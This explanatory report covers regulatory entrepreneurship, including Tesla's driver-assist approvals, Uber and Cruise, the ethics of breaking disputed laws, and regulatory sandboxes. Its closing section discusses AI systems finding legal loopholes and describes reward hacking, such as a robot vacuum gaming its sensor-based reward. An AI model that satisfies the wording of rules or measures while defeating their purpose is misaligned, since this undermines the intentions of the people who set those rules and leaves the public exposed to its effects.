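Tesla began offering rides in automated taxis in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the front passenger seats. The next month, Elon Musk predicted that the service would cover half the American population by the end of the year. Almost a year after the launch, Reuters (2026) found only about 50 robotaxis in Austin, some still carrying monitors. By October 2026 NHTSA estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis in total, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

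Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules require a brake pedal, and stol.it reports that Tesla did not apply for an exemption. NHTSA has ordered the company to explain under oath how the car complies. Tesla needed no legal change to release FSD, but it may well need one for the Cybercab, which it has already started building.

### Approval in Europe

EU rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on highways, so Tesla applied for an exemption for new technology. The Dutch regulator RDW tested its driver-assist system for about 18 months and approved it for Dutch roads on April 10, 2026. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that 11 other countries, including Italy, had recognized that approval by late November.

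Tesla also tried to mobilize its users. In November 2025 it encouraged owners to thank RDW for agreeing to a schedule. RDW (2025) asked people to stop because the messages took up its staff's time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule. Owners also wrote to Swedish and Norwegian officials, and Norway's road authority replied that it does not approve systems based on popularity, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*. France's transport minister softened his position after talking to Musk, but Tesla had also made concessions by the time the minister promised to vote for approval.

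Tesla agreed to monitor drivers more strictly and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers can now set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50. EU governments are due to vote on December 15, 2026, and approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would void the national approvals, though RDW had said a year earlier that the Dutch approval would remain valid.

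Approval would also require the European Commission to propose changing the general rules on driver assistance, as the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Tesla's European exemption could therefore help its rivals, whereas its early exemptions from American dealer laws excluded them.

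### Is FSD safer than a human driver?

Tesla reports that cars using FSD travel 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with 699,000 for the average American car, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*. That would make FSD about seven times safer. But Reuters and the researchers it consulted found several problems with the comparison:

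- Severity: Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but the national figure includes any crash after which a vehicle was towed, and many of those are milder. A former NHTSA statistician found that using airbag crashes for both reduced an earlier claim of ten times safer to about three.
- Age: the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of all brands have better safety equipment.
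- Timing: Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.
- Use: owners use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and drivers often turn such systems off in difficult traffic.

Manually driven Teslas, which Tesla says travel 2.3 million miles between major collisions, make a better baseline because they are similar in age to the cars using FSD and Tesla can count their crashes in the same way. Against that baseline, FSD's advantage falls to about 2.2 times, and differences in where people use it could explain some or all of that. Tesla acknowledges that its method relies on assumptions, but notes that they could also make human drivers look safer than they are, since many crashes go unreported to the police.

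Public data cannot settle the question. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. Tesla also routinely withholds details of FSD crashes as confidential, according to a letter from two senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

Tesla's *Article 39* reports 793,000 test miles in eight countries for its European application, without a collision caused by the system. At the American average that Tesla uses, a car would have about one major collision over that distance, and roughly a third of the time it would have none by luck. Tesla's engineers also drove the test cars, and they probably paid closer attention than ordinary owners would. The Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven 24 million kilometers (15 million miles) "without any relevant incidents". At Tesla's American rate,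 those cars would have had about three major collisions, so it matters what the authorities counted as relevant.

The available evidence does not show whether supervised FSD makes roads safer or more dangerous. The European Transport Safety Council's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of driver assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance equipment EU law already requires.

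### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the $150 state permit. It argued that its cars were not legally autonomous because an employee watched the road, and pointed out that Tesla's Autopilot did not need a permit. One of the cars ran a red light on the first day. The DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars within a week, and the company moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed it.

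On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The employee behind the wheel had been watching a video on her phone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber gave up the project in 2020. Leaving for a friendlier state had worked well for Uber's ride-hailing business, but Arizona's looser supervision exposed pedestrians to cars that were not ready.

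In August 2023, California gave Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because, it said, the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Suspending the permits gave California a faster remedy than a recall, and Cruise's passengers were unable to save the service.

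Waymo also obtained permits, and by May 2026 it was operating in 11 American metropolitan areas. It compares its cars' crashes with human drivers' crashes of equal severity in the same places, and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals. In 2025 its researchers reported that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. These results call for some caution because of the researchers' ties to the company, and crash rates leave out other harms. According to a report the two senators cite, officials said that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting in 2026. Still, Waymo has much better evidence than Tesla and has expanded much further with driverless cars, so seeking permits did not prevent growth.

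### Consent and the cost of delay

Suppose the software gives a driver a benefit *B* but adds a risk *u* to the driver and a risk *v* to everyone else, all measured in dollars. The driver will want to keep it if *B* is greater than *u*, but the public gains only if *B* is greater than *u* + *v*. If the software prevents crashes, *v* is negative and users may undervalue it. Either way, officials need crash data to estimate *v*, because a petition from satisfied owners provides no information about it.

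People on the road accept some danger from learner drivers, but they have decided, through elected governments, who may drive and after what test. Prior approval offers similar protection against software. Liability is an alternative, since a company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to count *v* among its costs. Business groups warn that the Benavides verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*), while plaintiffs' lawyers say such awards encourage safer products. But compensation comes only after an injury, and most of the responsibility may fall on a driver who cannot pay.

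The main reply is that delay also kills people if the software is safer than human drivers. Musk said that France's delay "will result in deaths". In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modeled introducing automated cars when they were only 10 percent safer than human drivers. In most scenarios, introducing them early saved more lives over several decades than waiting for nearly perfect cars, partly because the cars improved with use.

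This argument is sound if the software is safer from the start, which remains uncertain for FSD. The number of deaths caused by waiting also depends on how many cars would use it. The Netherlands has about 9 million cars and 700 road deaths a year, so an average group of 40,000 cars would account for about five deaths in 18 months. If FSD prevented 85 percent of them, as Tesla's claims about crashes imply, the delay for RDW's testing would have led to about four deaths; if it prevented 10 percent, fewer than one. A similar delay for most of the world's cars could lead to many thousands of deaths, but so could releasing dangerous software to that many cars.

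## Is it legitimate to act first and change the law later?

Acting first is easiest to defend when the law is truly unclear, the possible harm is small and reversible, and the people who would bear it can object in time. A firm that keeps operating after a court has ruled against it has the weakest case. In the cases in between, people mostly disagree about how much the public loses by waiting and whether a company may decide for itself that a rule deserves no respect.

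### The case for permissionless innovation

Permissionless innovation is the view that governments should allow new products by default and deal with problems after they appear. The Clinton administration took this approach to the internet in its 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The administration wanted private companies to lead, and any necessary rules to be simple, predictable and few. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defended the idea in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that nobody can foresee most of the benefits of a new technology, and that governments prevent the best outcomes when they base policy on worst-case scenarios. If a product hurts someone, courts can apply the ordinary law on fraud, negligence and broken contracts.

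Supporters also distrust rules that protect existing firms from competition. Barry and Pollman explain that such rules last because the protected firms gain a lot and often have a trade association, while each customer loses too little to fight back. The share of American workers who needed a license for their job rose from less than 5 percent in 1950 to more than 30 percent by the mid-2010s. Utah required people who wanted to braid hair for money to complete nearly two years of school and pay $16,000 in tuition. New York's taxi fleet grew from about 12,000 licensed cabs to 13,000 in seventy-five years, and Uber then added almost 12,000 cars in four years.

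The Swedish economists Niklas Elert and Magnus Henrekson (2016) use the term "evasive entrepreneurship" for seeking profit by using an innovation to get around existing rules. They argue that it can keep outdated rules from stifling an economy and can push governments to change them. A working service also gives legislators evidence about demand and safety that a forecast cannot. But Elert and Henrekson accept that evasion can also be unproductive or destructive.

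A government that follows the 1997 framework chooses not to write certain rules. That does not entitle a firm to break existing rules, so someone could support permissionless innovation and still think Uber should have waited. Thierer went further in *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020), defending some deliberate evasion as a check on governments that fail to update their laws.

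### The case for precaution

Precautionary regulation requires a firm to show that a possibly harmful product is acceptably safe before introducing it. Governments agreed to a weaker version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The burden of proof falls on the firm because it knows the product best and will earn the profit. Suing afterwards is a poor substitute when the injury is permanent, or when the harm is spread so thinly over millions of people that none of them has a reason to sue. Jotwell's review of Barry and Pollman adds that regulators often understand a new technology less well than the company does, and that a delay for careful study is better than a hasty decision.

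The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. Refusing a new medicine leaves patients to suffer from the disease, so the principle would forbid refusing it as well as approving it. People overlook this, he argued, because they notice vivid risks and ignore others. The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in 2014 that a sensible version avoids the problem. It should never recommend a measure that it would also forbid, and it should prefer the remaining measure with the fewest drawbacks. A regulator might then allow a small trial instead of banning a product.

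Supporters of permissionless innovation count on governments being able to fix problems later. Regulatory entrepreneurship fits this theory badly, because a firm that tries to become too big to ban is working to make later correction harder. San Francisco could still remove the scooters after ten weeks, but by the time it could enforce its rental rules against Airbnb, some owners were apparently relying on income from guests to pay their mortgages.

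### The duty to obey a disputed law

Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, argues that the strategy is presumptively unethical in a democracy, even a flawed one. Every business expects others to leave its money and premises alone. Its rights to them come largely from the law, without which nobody could own a share or a bank deposit. The law also sets the terms of competition, so a hotel owner has a right to face only competitors that operate legally. A landlord who rents out apartments illegally violates that right, and cannot fairly demand that others respect the landlord's own rights.

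In Hughes's view, a business that relies on large or complex property rights has a duty to obey a rule if reasonable people defend the rule in good faith and the business can get a hearing through politics. Laws requiring racial segregation had no reasonable defense, so breaking them was admirable. He also sees no good-faith defense for a 2014 French law that stopped services like Uber's from showing customers the locations of cars before booking, because its only apparent purpose was to protect taxi companies.

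A firm that says it breaks a rule only in order to change it can still succeed, Hughes argues, without persuading anyone who supports the rule. Suppose 10 percent of a city's residents ignore a ban on short rentals, and officials cannot find them without intrusive surveillance. The ban then fails even if the other 90 percent want to keep it.

Uber's conduct in Philadelphia is a hard case for this argument. When Uber launched UberX there in 2014, it could plausibly claim that the taxi rules did not apply, and Hughes accepts that this may have justified starting. A court then ruled that the rules did apply, but Uber kept operating until the state changed the law in 2016. Uber's defenders point out that taxi license owners strongly influenced the local regulator, and that a Republican governor had appointed most of the regulator's board although the city is overwhelmingly Democratic. Hughes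 finds this troubling, but he thinks Uber should have gone to the state legislature, since by 2014 it could afford well-connected advisers.

Hughes takes the legislature's decision in 2016 as evidence that it would have listened earlier. The evidence is weak, because by then Uber had been carrying passengers in Philadelphia for two years. But operating illegally can also keep a company from being heard. The Dutch transport ministry refused to discuss new rules with Uber while UberPop was running.

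Edelman's *When Your Competitors Ignore the Law* argues that once one firm in an industry breaks the law, its competitors have to do the same or fall behind. Uber's history supports this, since it launched UberX in response to Lyft and Sidecar. Edelman therefore favors severe penalties, and cites Pennsylvania's $49 million penalty against Uber for operating in defiance of a state order. The state's utility commission reduced that penalty to $11.4 million in 2016.

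### Is it civil disobedience?

In 2015 the political scientist Charles Murray urged American companies to break regulations they considered "pointless, stupid or tyrannical", as acts of civil disobedience. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not ‘Civil Disobedience’* replied that he had misunderstood the concept. Civil disobedience usually means deliberately breaking a law for reasons of conscience. Ostas (2010), in *Civil Disobedience in a Business Context*, gives the example of Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail for refusing to pay a tax that supported slavery and war. Martin Luther King Jr., quoted in Wikipedia's *Civil disobedience*, thought that a person who breaks an unjust law and willingly accepts jail shows respect for law.

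Regulatory entrepreneurs most resemble people engaged in civil disobedience in their openness. Uber and Airbnb advertised what they were doing. But Uber also used its Greyball software to hide its cars from inspectors, which a protester trying to make a public point would not do.

Companies that act first and try to change the law later usually do so for profit, although a founder may also sincerely believe that a rule is unjust. A company can also take a legal risk for a cause. *Rogue Corporations* (Pace, 2020) discusses Dick's Sporting Goods, a retailer that stopped selling guns to people under 21 after a school shooting in 2018 and then faced claims of illegal age discrimination. The retailer gave up sales by making this change, which makes it easier to believe that it acted for a cause.

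Companies rarely accept punishment in King's sense. According to Hughes, Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines in Miami-Dade County, Florida, as a cost of doing business. A fine paid with investors' money involves little personal sacrifice, and the companies hoped to earn it back.

In *Corporate Disobedience*, Pollman (2018) examines many kinds of corporate lawbreaking without giving a simple verdict on them. Her examples include brewers who defied prohibition in the nineteenth century, a cereal company that advertised the health benefits of fiber despite federal rules, and technology firms that refused to help governments access users' data. Some of this activity was harmful, and some led to better laws. She suggests asking whether a company acted openly, whether it sought to change or clarify the law or only reacted to enforcement, and whether it acted for profit. The answers help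 judge the company's conduct but do not excuse it from liability.

Corporate law requires companies to act lawfully. Pollman notes in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* that courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have let shareholders' claims proceed against directors who consciously flouted the law. But shareholders profit when lawbreaking succeeds, so they have little reason to sue unless it fails.

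### Do users speak for the public?

Political economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for the coalitions behind many laws. Both groups supported limits on liquor sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the limits removed legal competition. Barry and Pollman describe regulatory entrepreneurs as bootleggers who create their own Baptists. Uber's drivers and Airbnb's hosts filled the Baptists' role. Barry and Pollman are cautiously optimistic about the results, because nobody had organized the people who wanted more taxis or cheaper rooms, and officials had rarely heard from them.

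Stemler (2019), in *Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy*, objects that platforms not only ask users for support but also exploit their irrational behavior, and that the resulting laws strengthen the platforms' dominance. Calo and Rosenblat (2017), in *The Taking Economy*, also criticize the companies' advantage in information and power, and propose updating consumer protection law in response. Uber's "de Blasio" feature illustrates the problem, because passengers could not check the wait times it predicted.

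In a 2015 essay, Frank Pasquale and Siva Vaidhyanathan called the strategy "corporate nullification" and compared it to Southern governors' defiance of federal desegregation orders. A firm that wins its following by ignoring regulations also has a political advantage over rivals that obeyed them and stayed small.

A petition in an app records only supporters, so a referendum is a better test of what the public wants, even when the company spends far more than its opponents. The companies lost the vote in Austin but won in San Francisco and on Proposition 22.

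People who want a service may still dislike the rules its owner wants. Uber often pushed for less insurance and weaker background checks than regulators favored, and passengers who signed a petition to keep the service had not necessarily considered either issue. A group called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a failed 2015 ballot measure to legalize marijuana in Ohio, which would have allowed the crop to be grown only at ten sites owned by the group's backers.

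### Testing popularity against the evidence from ride-hailing

Barry and Pollman think popular support usually indicates that a legal change is good, but they describe two situations in which it is weak evidence. One is when the costs fall outside the jurisdiction. A town's residents might support looser pollution rules if the river carries the waste to other towns. The other is when people are poorly informed or unlikely to protect their own interests, as with gambling addicts.

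Ride-hailing fits the first situation only partly. Its emissions spread beyond the city, but its traffic slows most people within the city, including those who never use the app. A 2019 study by Gregory Erhardt and colleagues, which Hughes cites, found that ride-hailing was the biggest contributor to growing congestion in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016. Time lost to weekday delays rose by 62 percent, and the researchers estimated that it would have risen by 22 percent without ride-hailing. City voters can at least weigh these delays, and New York's council did so when it capped new ride-hailing cars in 2018.

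The second situation fits drivers better than passengers. Hughes notes that the companies advertise gross earnings and leave drivers to work out their costs for fuel, repairs and depreciation. In 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle federal charges that it had exaggerated drivers' earnings. It had claimed a median income of more than $90,000 a year in New York, where the government put the figure at $61,000. A driver who believed the higher figure and opposed a ban was defending a job that typically paid much less.

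Passengers benefited greatly. Peter Cohen and colleagues (2016) estimated that UberX gave Americans $6.8 billion of consumer surplus in 2015, the difference between what passengers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Uber rounded its price increases at busy times, so people in nearly identical conditions saw different fares, and the economists measured how many took the ride at each fare. Some of the economists worked for Uber, and investors' subsidies paid for part of this benefit. Drivers also gained from flexible hours.

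Estimates of the effect on traffic deaths conflict. Brad Greenwood and Sunil Wattal (2017) found about 4 to 6 percent fewer alcohol-related deaths after UberX entered California cities, while Noli Brazil and David Kirk (2016) found no effect in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi later estimated that ride-hailing increased traffic deaths by about 3 percent. All three studies relied on launch dates. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis (2021) obtained Uber's trip data and showed that launch dates are a poor measure of how much people use the service. Using the trip data, they found 4 percent fewer traffic deaths overall, mostly because of declines at night and on weekends.

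Their result is the most convincing of the four, but it depends on data that Uber chose to share. The disagreement matters because a small effect on deaths can outweigh everything else. About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, so a 3 percent increase would mean roughly 1,000 more deaths. Federal agencies value a life at about $10 million, so those deaths would cost about $10 billion, more than passengers' entire estimated gain.

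Owners of taxi licenses lost heavily. In New York the price of a license, called a medallion, passed $1 million around 2014 and fell below $200,000 by 2018. With about 13,500 medallions, the paper loss came to roughly $11 billion. Much of this was a transfer, because the price reflected what owners could earn while the city kept competitors out. Reckless lending had also inflated the price, as the New York Times reported in 2019. But many owners were immigrant drivers who had borrowed to buy in good faith, and the city agreed in 2021 to back a plan that reduced their debts. Biber and colleagues recommend that the law be neutral by default between old and new kinds of business, and that officials consider separately whether to compensate those who relied on the old rules.

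These estimates compare ride-hailing with no ride-hailing, so they do not show what the public gained from Uber's decision to launch without permission. Passengers gained about a year of benefits if permission would have come a year later, and all of the benefits if it would never have come. New York's nearly fixed number of taxis suggests that some cities would have refused for a very long time. But the deregulation of American air cargo and Swedish taxis shows that governments sometimes lift such limits through ordinary politics.

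## Can regulatory sandboxes replace launching without permission?

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a product under relaxed rules, but with limits and supervision. This can replace launching without permission for a firm that needs a license or the trust of investors. It offers little to a firm that can reach millions of users before a regulator decides on its application.

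### Where a sandbox fits among the options

Biber and colleagues describe four ways officials can respond to a new business: block it, exempt it, apply the old rules or write new ones. Officials have all four choices if the firm relies on a disputed reading of the law, as Uber did. If the law plainly exempts the business, or no law covers it, they can't block it or apply the old rules without new legislation. Exempting the newcomer hurts existing firms most, so it gives them the best claim to compensation.

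Officials may want to keep a rule's purpose, such as making sure every paying guest can escape from a fire, but not know how to apply it. A 500-room hotel has staff who can meet the fire inspector, but someone who rents out a spare room ten days a year may be at work when the inspector calls. Officials need another way to check the room, and they may not know in advance what will work.

A sandbox temporarily exempts a few firms from particular requirements so that the regulator can watch what happens before it decides on permanent rules. If the regulator keeps extending the relief and never writes new rules, the sandbox becomes an ordinary exemption for the firms it admitted. A firm that no rule restrains gains little from a sandbox.

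### The British model

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies, announced the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and admitted its first firms a year later. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022). The British process has four steps:

- Application: the firm submits a test plan, which must explain how it will protect customers and compensate them if something goes wrong.
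- Selection: the FCA admits firms that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and need its help. It received 69 applications for the first round and accepted 24.
- Testing: for about six months, the firm serves a limited number of customers, usually under a restricted license, and reports regularly. A case officer at the FCA helps it design the test and understand the rules.
- Exit: the firm submits a final report. It can then apply for a full license, agree with the FCA that it does not need one, or change its business.

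The FCA could waive or modify its own rules for a test, or promise not to take enforcement action, but it could not set aside an act of Parliament. As a result, much of the help it gave firms was advice and a more limited license to start with. The FCA admitted 118 firms in five rounds between November 2016 and April 2019. Since August 2021, firms have been able to apply at any time.

### Did it help the firms?

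*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examines whether entering the British sandbox helped firms raise money. The study started with the 118 admitted firms, removed large companies and those with incomplete records, and tracked the remaining 56 start-ups' funding each quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

The economists compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. They also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 financial start-ups that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and a few other traits. In both comparisons, firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6 percent.

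The 15 percent figure is less precise than it sounds. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the size of the estimate depends partly on the unit used to measure money. They report that other statistical methods supported the finding. They also give the increase as $700,000, but they got this figure by taking 15 percent of the average deal.

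Young and small firms benefited most from the sandbox. Investors apparently treated admission as a certificate of quality, since more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who would have known least about the firms. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the FCA's advice was useful to the others. The effect appeared within two quarters and faded after about two years.

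*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that sandbox firms were significantly more likely to survive than comparable firms and obtained more patents.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the FCA chose firms that seemed innovative and ready to test, and these might have done better even without the sandbox. Comparing early with late entrants reduces this problem, since the FCA eventually chose both groups and they had raised money at similar rates beforehand. But firms decided when to apply, and some may have applied just before approaching investors. The matched firms resembled the sandbox firms in their recorded characteristics but may have differed in the quality of their ideas. Comparing admitted firms with applicants that the FCA narrowly rejected would provide better evidence.

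The sandbox may also have moved money between firms without increasing the total. If investors backed a sandbox firm instead of a similar firm outside, the comparison with outside firms exaggerates the benefit. Cornelli and colleagues considered this unlikely because the firms' deals were small next to British venture capital as a whole. However, investors may have set aside only a limited amount for each type of financial start-up. In the 2020 paper, Cornelli and colleagues also acknowledged that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability.

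### Utah's legal-services sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in August 2020. American states generally allow only lawyers to own law firms or give legal advice. Utah let approved companies depart from both rules if they reported regularly on their services and on complaints.

The companies reported far less than one complaint of harm per thousand services. This is encouraging, but complaints miss some harm, because a client may not discover a mistake in a will or a contract for years. A fair judgment would also require a comparable figure for ordinary lawyers.

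The court first planned a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years. It later moved the program's administration to the state bar and admitted only companies that could show they would help Utahns who lacked affordable legal services. The number of participants fell. Arizona skipped the trial stage and in 2021 created a permanent license for law firms with nonlawyer owners. A company in Utah's sandbox had less security, because its permission was temporary and it had few customers who might have objected when the court changed the terms.

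### AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up or join at least one sandbox for AI systems. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it by a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes that when the EU provisionally agreed to the delay in May, only one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox.

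That country was Spain. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 systems in the act's high-risk category, and that the Spanish authority drew on the experience for guidelines it published that December. Jalakas writes in *A small market can be a competitive advantage* that Spain completed this pilot in June 2026.

A company in an EU sandbox faces no administrative fines for breaching the AI Act during the test if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others. A new EU regulation sets common rules for the sandboxes, including free access for small firms, according to newmoney's Greek news report *ΕΕ*. Applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially since its launch. A firm that launches first therefore can't use the sandbox later to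 legalize the same product.

The EU also plans its own sandbox, which its AI Office would run from 2028, according to the law firm CMS. On December 4, 2026, member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all industries (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are not binding, but *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) argues that the European Commission's proposal for them could help simplify regulation from the bottom up.

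American AI sandboxes have so far come from the states. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how Utah's Office of AI Policy agrees on customized supervision with each company and studies what new rules the state might need. In January 2026, Utah announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could issue them without that review. Renewing a prescription normally requires a licensed professional, so Doctronic had a strong reason to seek the state's agreement.

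Texas has offered a sandbox since January 2026 under a 2025 law. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, and the state will not punish the company for breaking waived rules. The company must report every quarter. Texas does not waive the law's core bans, such as its ban on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports sandboxes throughout the country, as Sentinella and Casovan note. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable up to a total of ten years. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. Ten years would be long enough for a company to build a large constituency, so such a bill could help regulatory entrepreneurs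 more than it restrained them.

### Which firms would choose a sandbox?

A firm will apply to a sandbox if launching without permission would hurt it more than waiting. In Britain, running a regulated financial business without authorization is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and banks and investors are wary of unlicensed firms, so a start-up there loses little by waiting for the FCA. Coinbase, which had asked the SEC for rules, might have welcomed a sandbox. Binance probably would not have, because it was already winning customers without a license.

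A sandbox also delays launch. The AI Act gives authorities three months to decide on an application, according to the text reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*. If a test then takes six months, a firm that could have launched with 1,000 users and doubled every three months misses the chance to reach 8,000 by the end. The delay may be reasonable if the firm gets a license in return. But ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022, before a three-month deadline would have passed. It also needed no license for most of what people used it for, so a sandbox would have offered its developer little in return for the delay.

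A sandbox's limit on customers protects the public during a test, but it also stops a firm from becoming too big to ban. This gives a regulatory entrepreneur a reason to avoid the limit, because a firm with a few hundred customers has hardly anyone to mobilize if the regulator says no after six months.

Portland, Oregon, gave Uber a trial much like a sandbox, but only after Uber had launched there without permission in December 2014. The city sued, and Uber suspended its service. In April 2015 the city council approved a 120-day trial for Uber and Lyft, and that December it adopted permanent rules. Launching illegally probably got Uber its trial sooner than an application would have.

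Small trials are also a poor test of some products. With only 100 cars, a ride-hailing service would leave passengers waiting too long, as UberPop did in Munich, and officials might wrongly conclude that nobody wanted it. A trial that small also wouldn't reveal the congestion that appeared in San Francisco once there were thousands of cars. A regulator could raise the limit in stages, as long as it could still stop the service at each stage.

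### Capture and lowered standards

Critics worry that a regulator will become too sympathetic to the firms it admits. Its staff chose them and worked closely with them for months, and everyone involved wants a success to announce. The Regulatory Review also reports the criticism that a sandbox gives firms a façade of legitimacy without dealing with wider risks. The British funding study can't settle this, since investors would reward the FCA's approval whether it reflected a firm's quality or the regulator's favoritism. Cornelli and colleagues cite the opposite concern from SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who warned in 2018 that a regulator running a sandbox could become a gatekeeper and slow innovation.

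Firms that launch without permission also lobby officials, as Uber did when it had millions of users. A sandbox at least lets the regulator set terms while the firm is small. Publishing the admission criteria, each waiver and the test results would make favoritism easier to detect, and a fixed end date would force the regulator to justify any extension. The AI Act requires transparent criteria and annual reports on the sandboxes. But these safeguards cost money, and an agency without enough staff may supervise badly while appearing to vouch for the firms.

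Sandboxes can also lower standards if governments compete to attract companies. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage" between member states, and Marcelin also expects some AI companies might choose the country with the least strict sandbox. The EU's common rules should reduce this risk, but national authorities will still differ in funding and expertise. The American states have no such common rules, so a company can compare what Utah and Texas offer.

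A regulator can make it easier for a firm to comply with a rule without giving up what the rule protects. In the fire-safety example, it might accept a video inspection of a spare room but still require a usable exit. Keeping the firm liable for injuries also helps maintain standards. Some critics object that full liability will discourage companies from joining, especially small ones. Where insurers can estimate the risk, requiring insurance would be a better answer than removing liability, which would leave injured people to cover their own losses. Liability and insurance protect people less well when a test could kill someone who never agreed to take part, as Uber's self-driving test did in Arizona, so such a product needs good safety evidence before the test begins.

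## Can AI systems find gaps in the law?

AI systems can find gaps in legal rules, including many that officials later closed, but in published tests they have been poor at telling which of their ideas would work. Both results matter to firms that would rather not apply to a regulatory sandbox, since they need a reading of the law that lets them start without permission. Until now, founders and their lawyers have mostly found such readings by hand.

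### Loopholes as software bugs

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, compared law to software in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). The tax code takes in information about a person's finances and produces an amount owed, much as a program turns input into output. Like any long program, it contains mistakes. Some of these mistakes are loopholes, which tax lawyers and accountants look for as part of their work. Schneier calls the use of a loophole a hack, meaning something that a system allows but its designers did not intend or expect. He counts Uber and Airbnb among the companies that have hacked regulations.

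Software companies can often correct a mistake within days, but legislatures are slower. The 2017 American tax law accidentally gave some bereaved military families unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Congress took two years to correct this, until December 2019, though hardly anyone opposed the change. Schneier mistakenly wrote that it was still uncorrected almost four years after the law passed.

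Schneier worries mainly about speed. In *New Book*, a Schneier on Security post announcing his later book *A Hacker's Mind*, he argued that governments' methods for closing loopholes date from a time when only people looked for them. He thinks those methods would fail if an AI system found dozens or hundreds of loopholes in financial regulations.

Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* describes two ways AI systems could find gaps in the law. Someone may tell a system to search the world's tax codes for profitable loopholes, or a system may exploit a loophole that nobody asked it to look for. The second possibility is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. In one well-known case, a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not triggering its bumper sensors. It had no sensors on its back, so it learned to drive backwards and kept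 hitting the furniture. Laws also rely on measures, such as the number of nights in a stay, so a system trained to score well under a set of rules may learn to satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose.

### The SocioHack experiment

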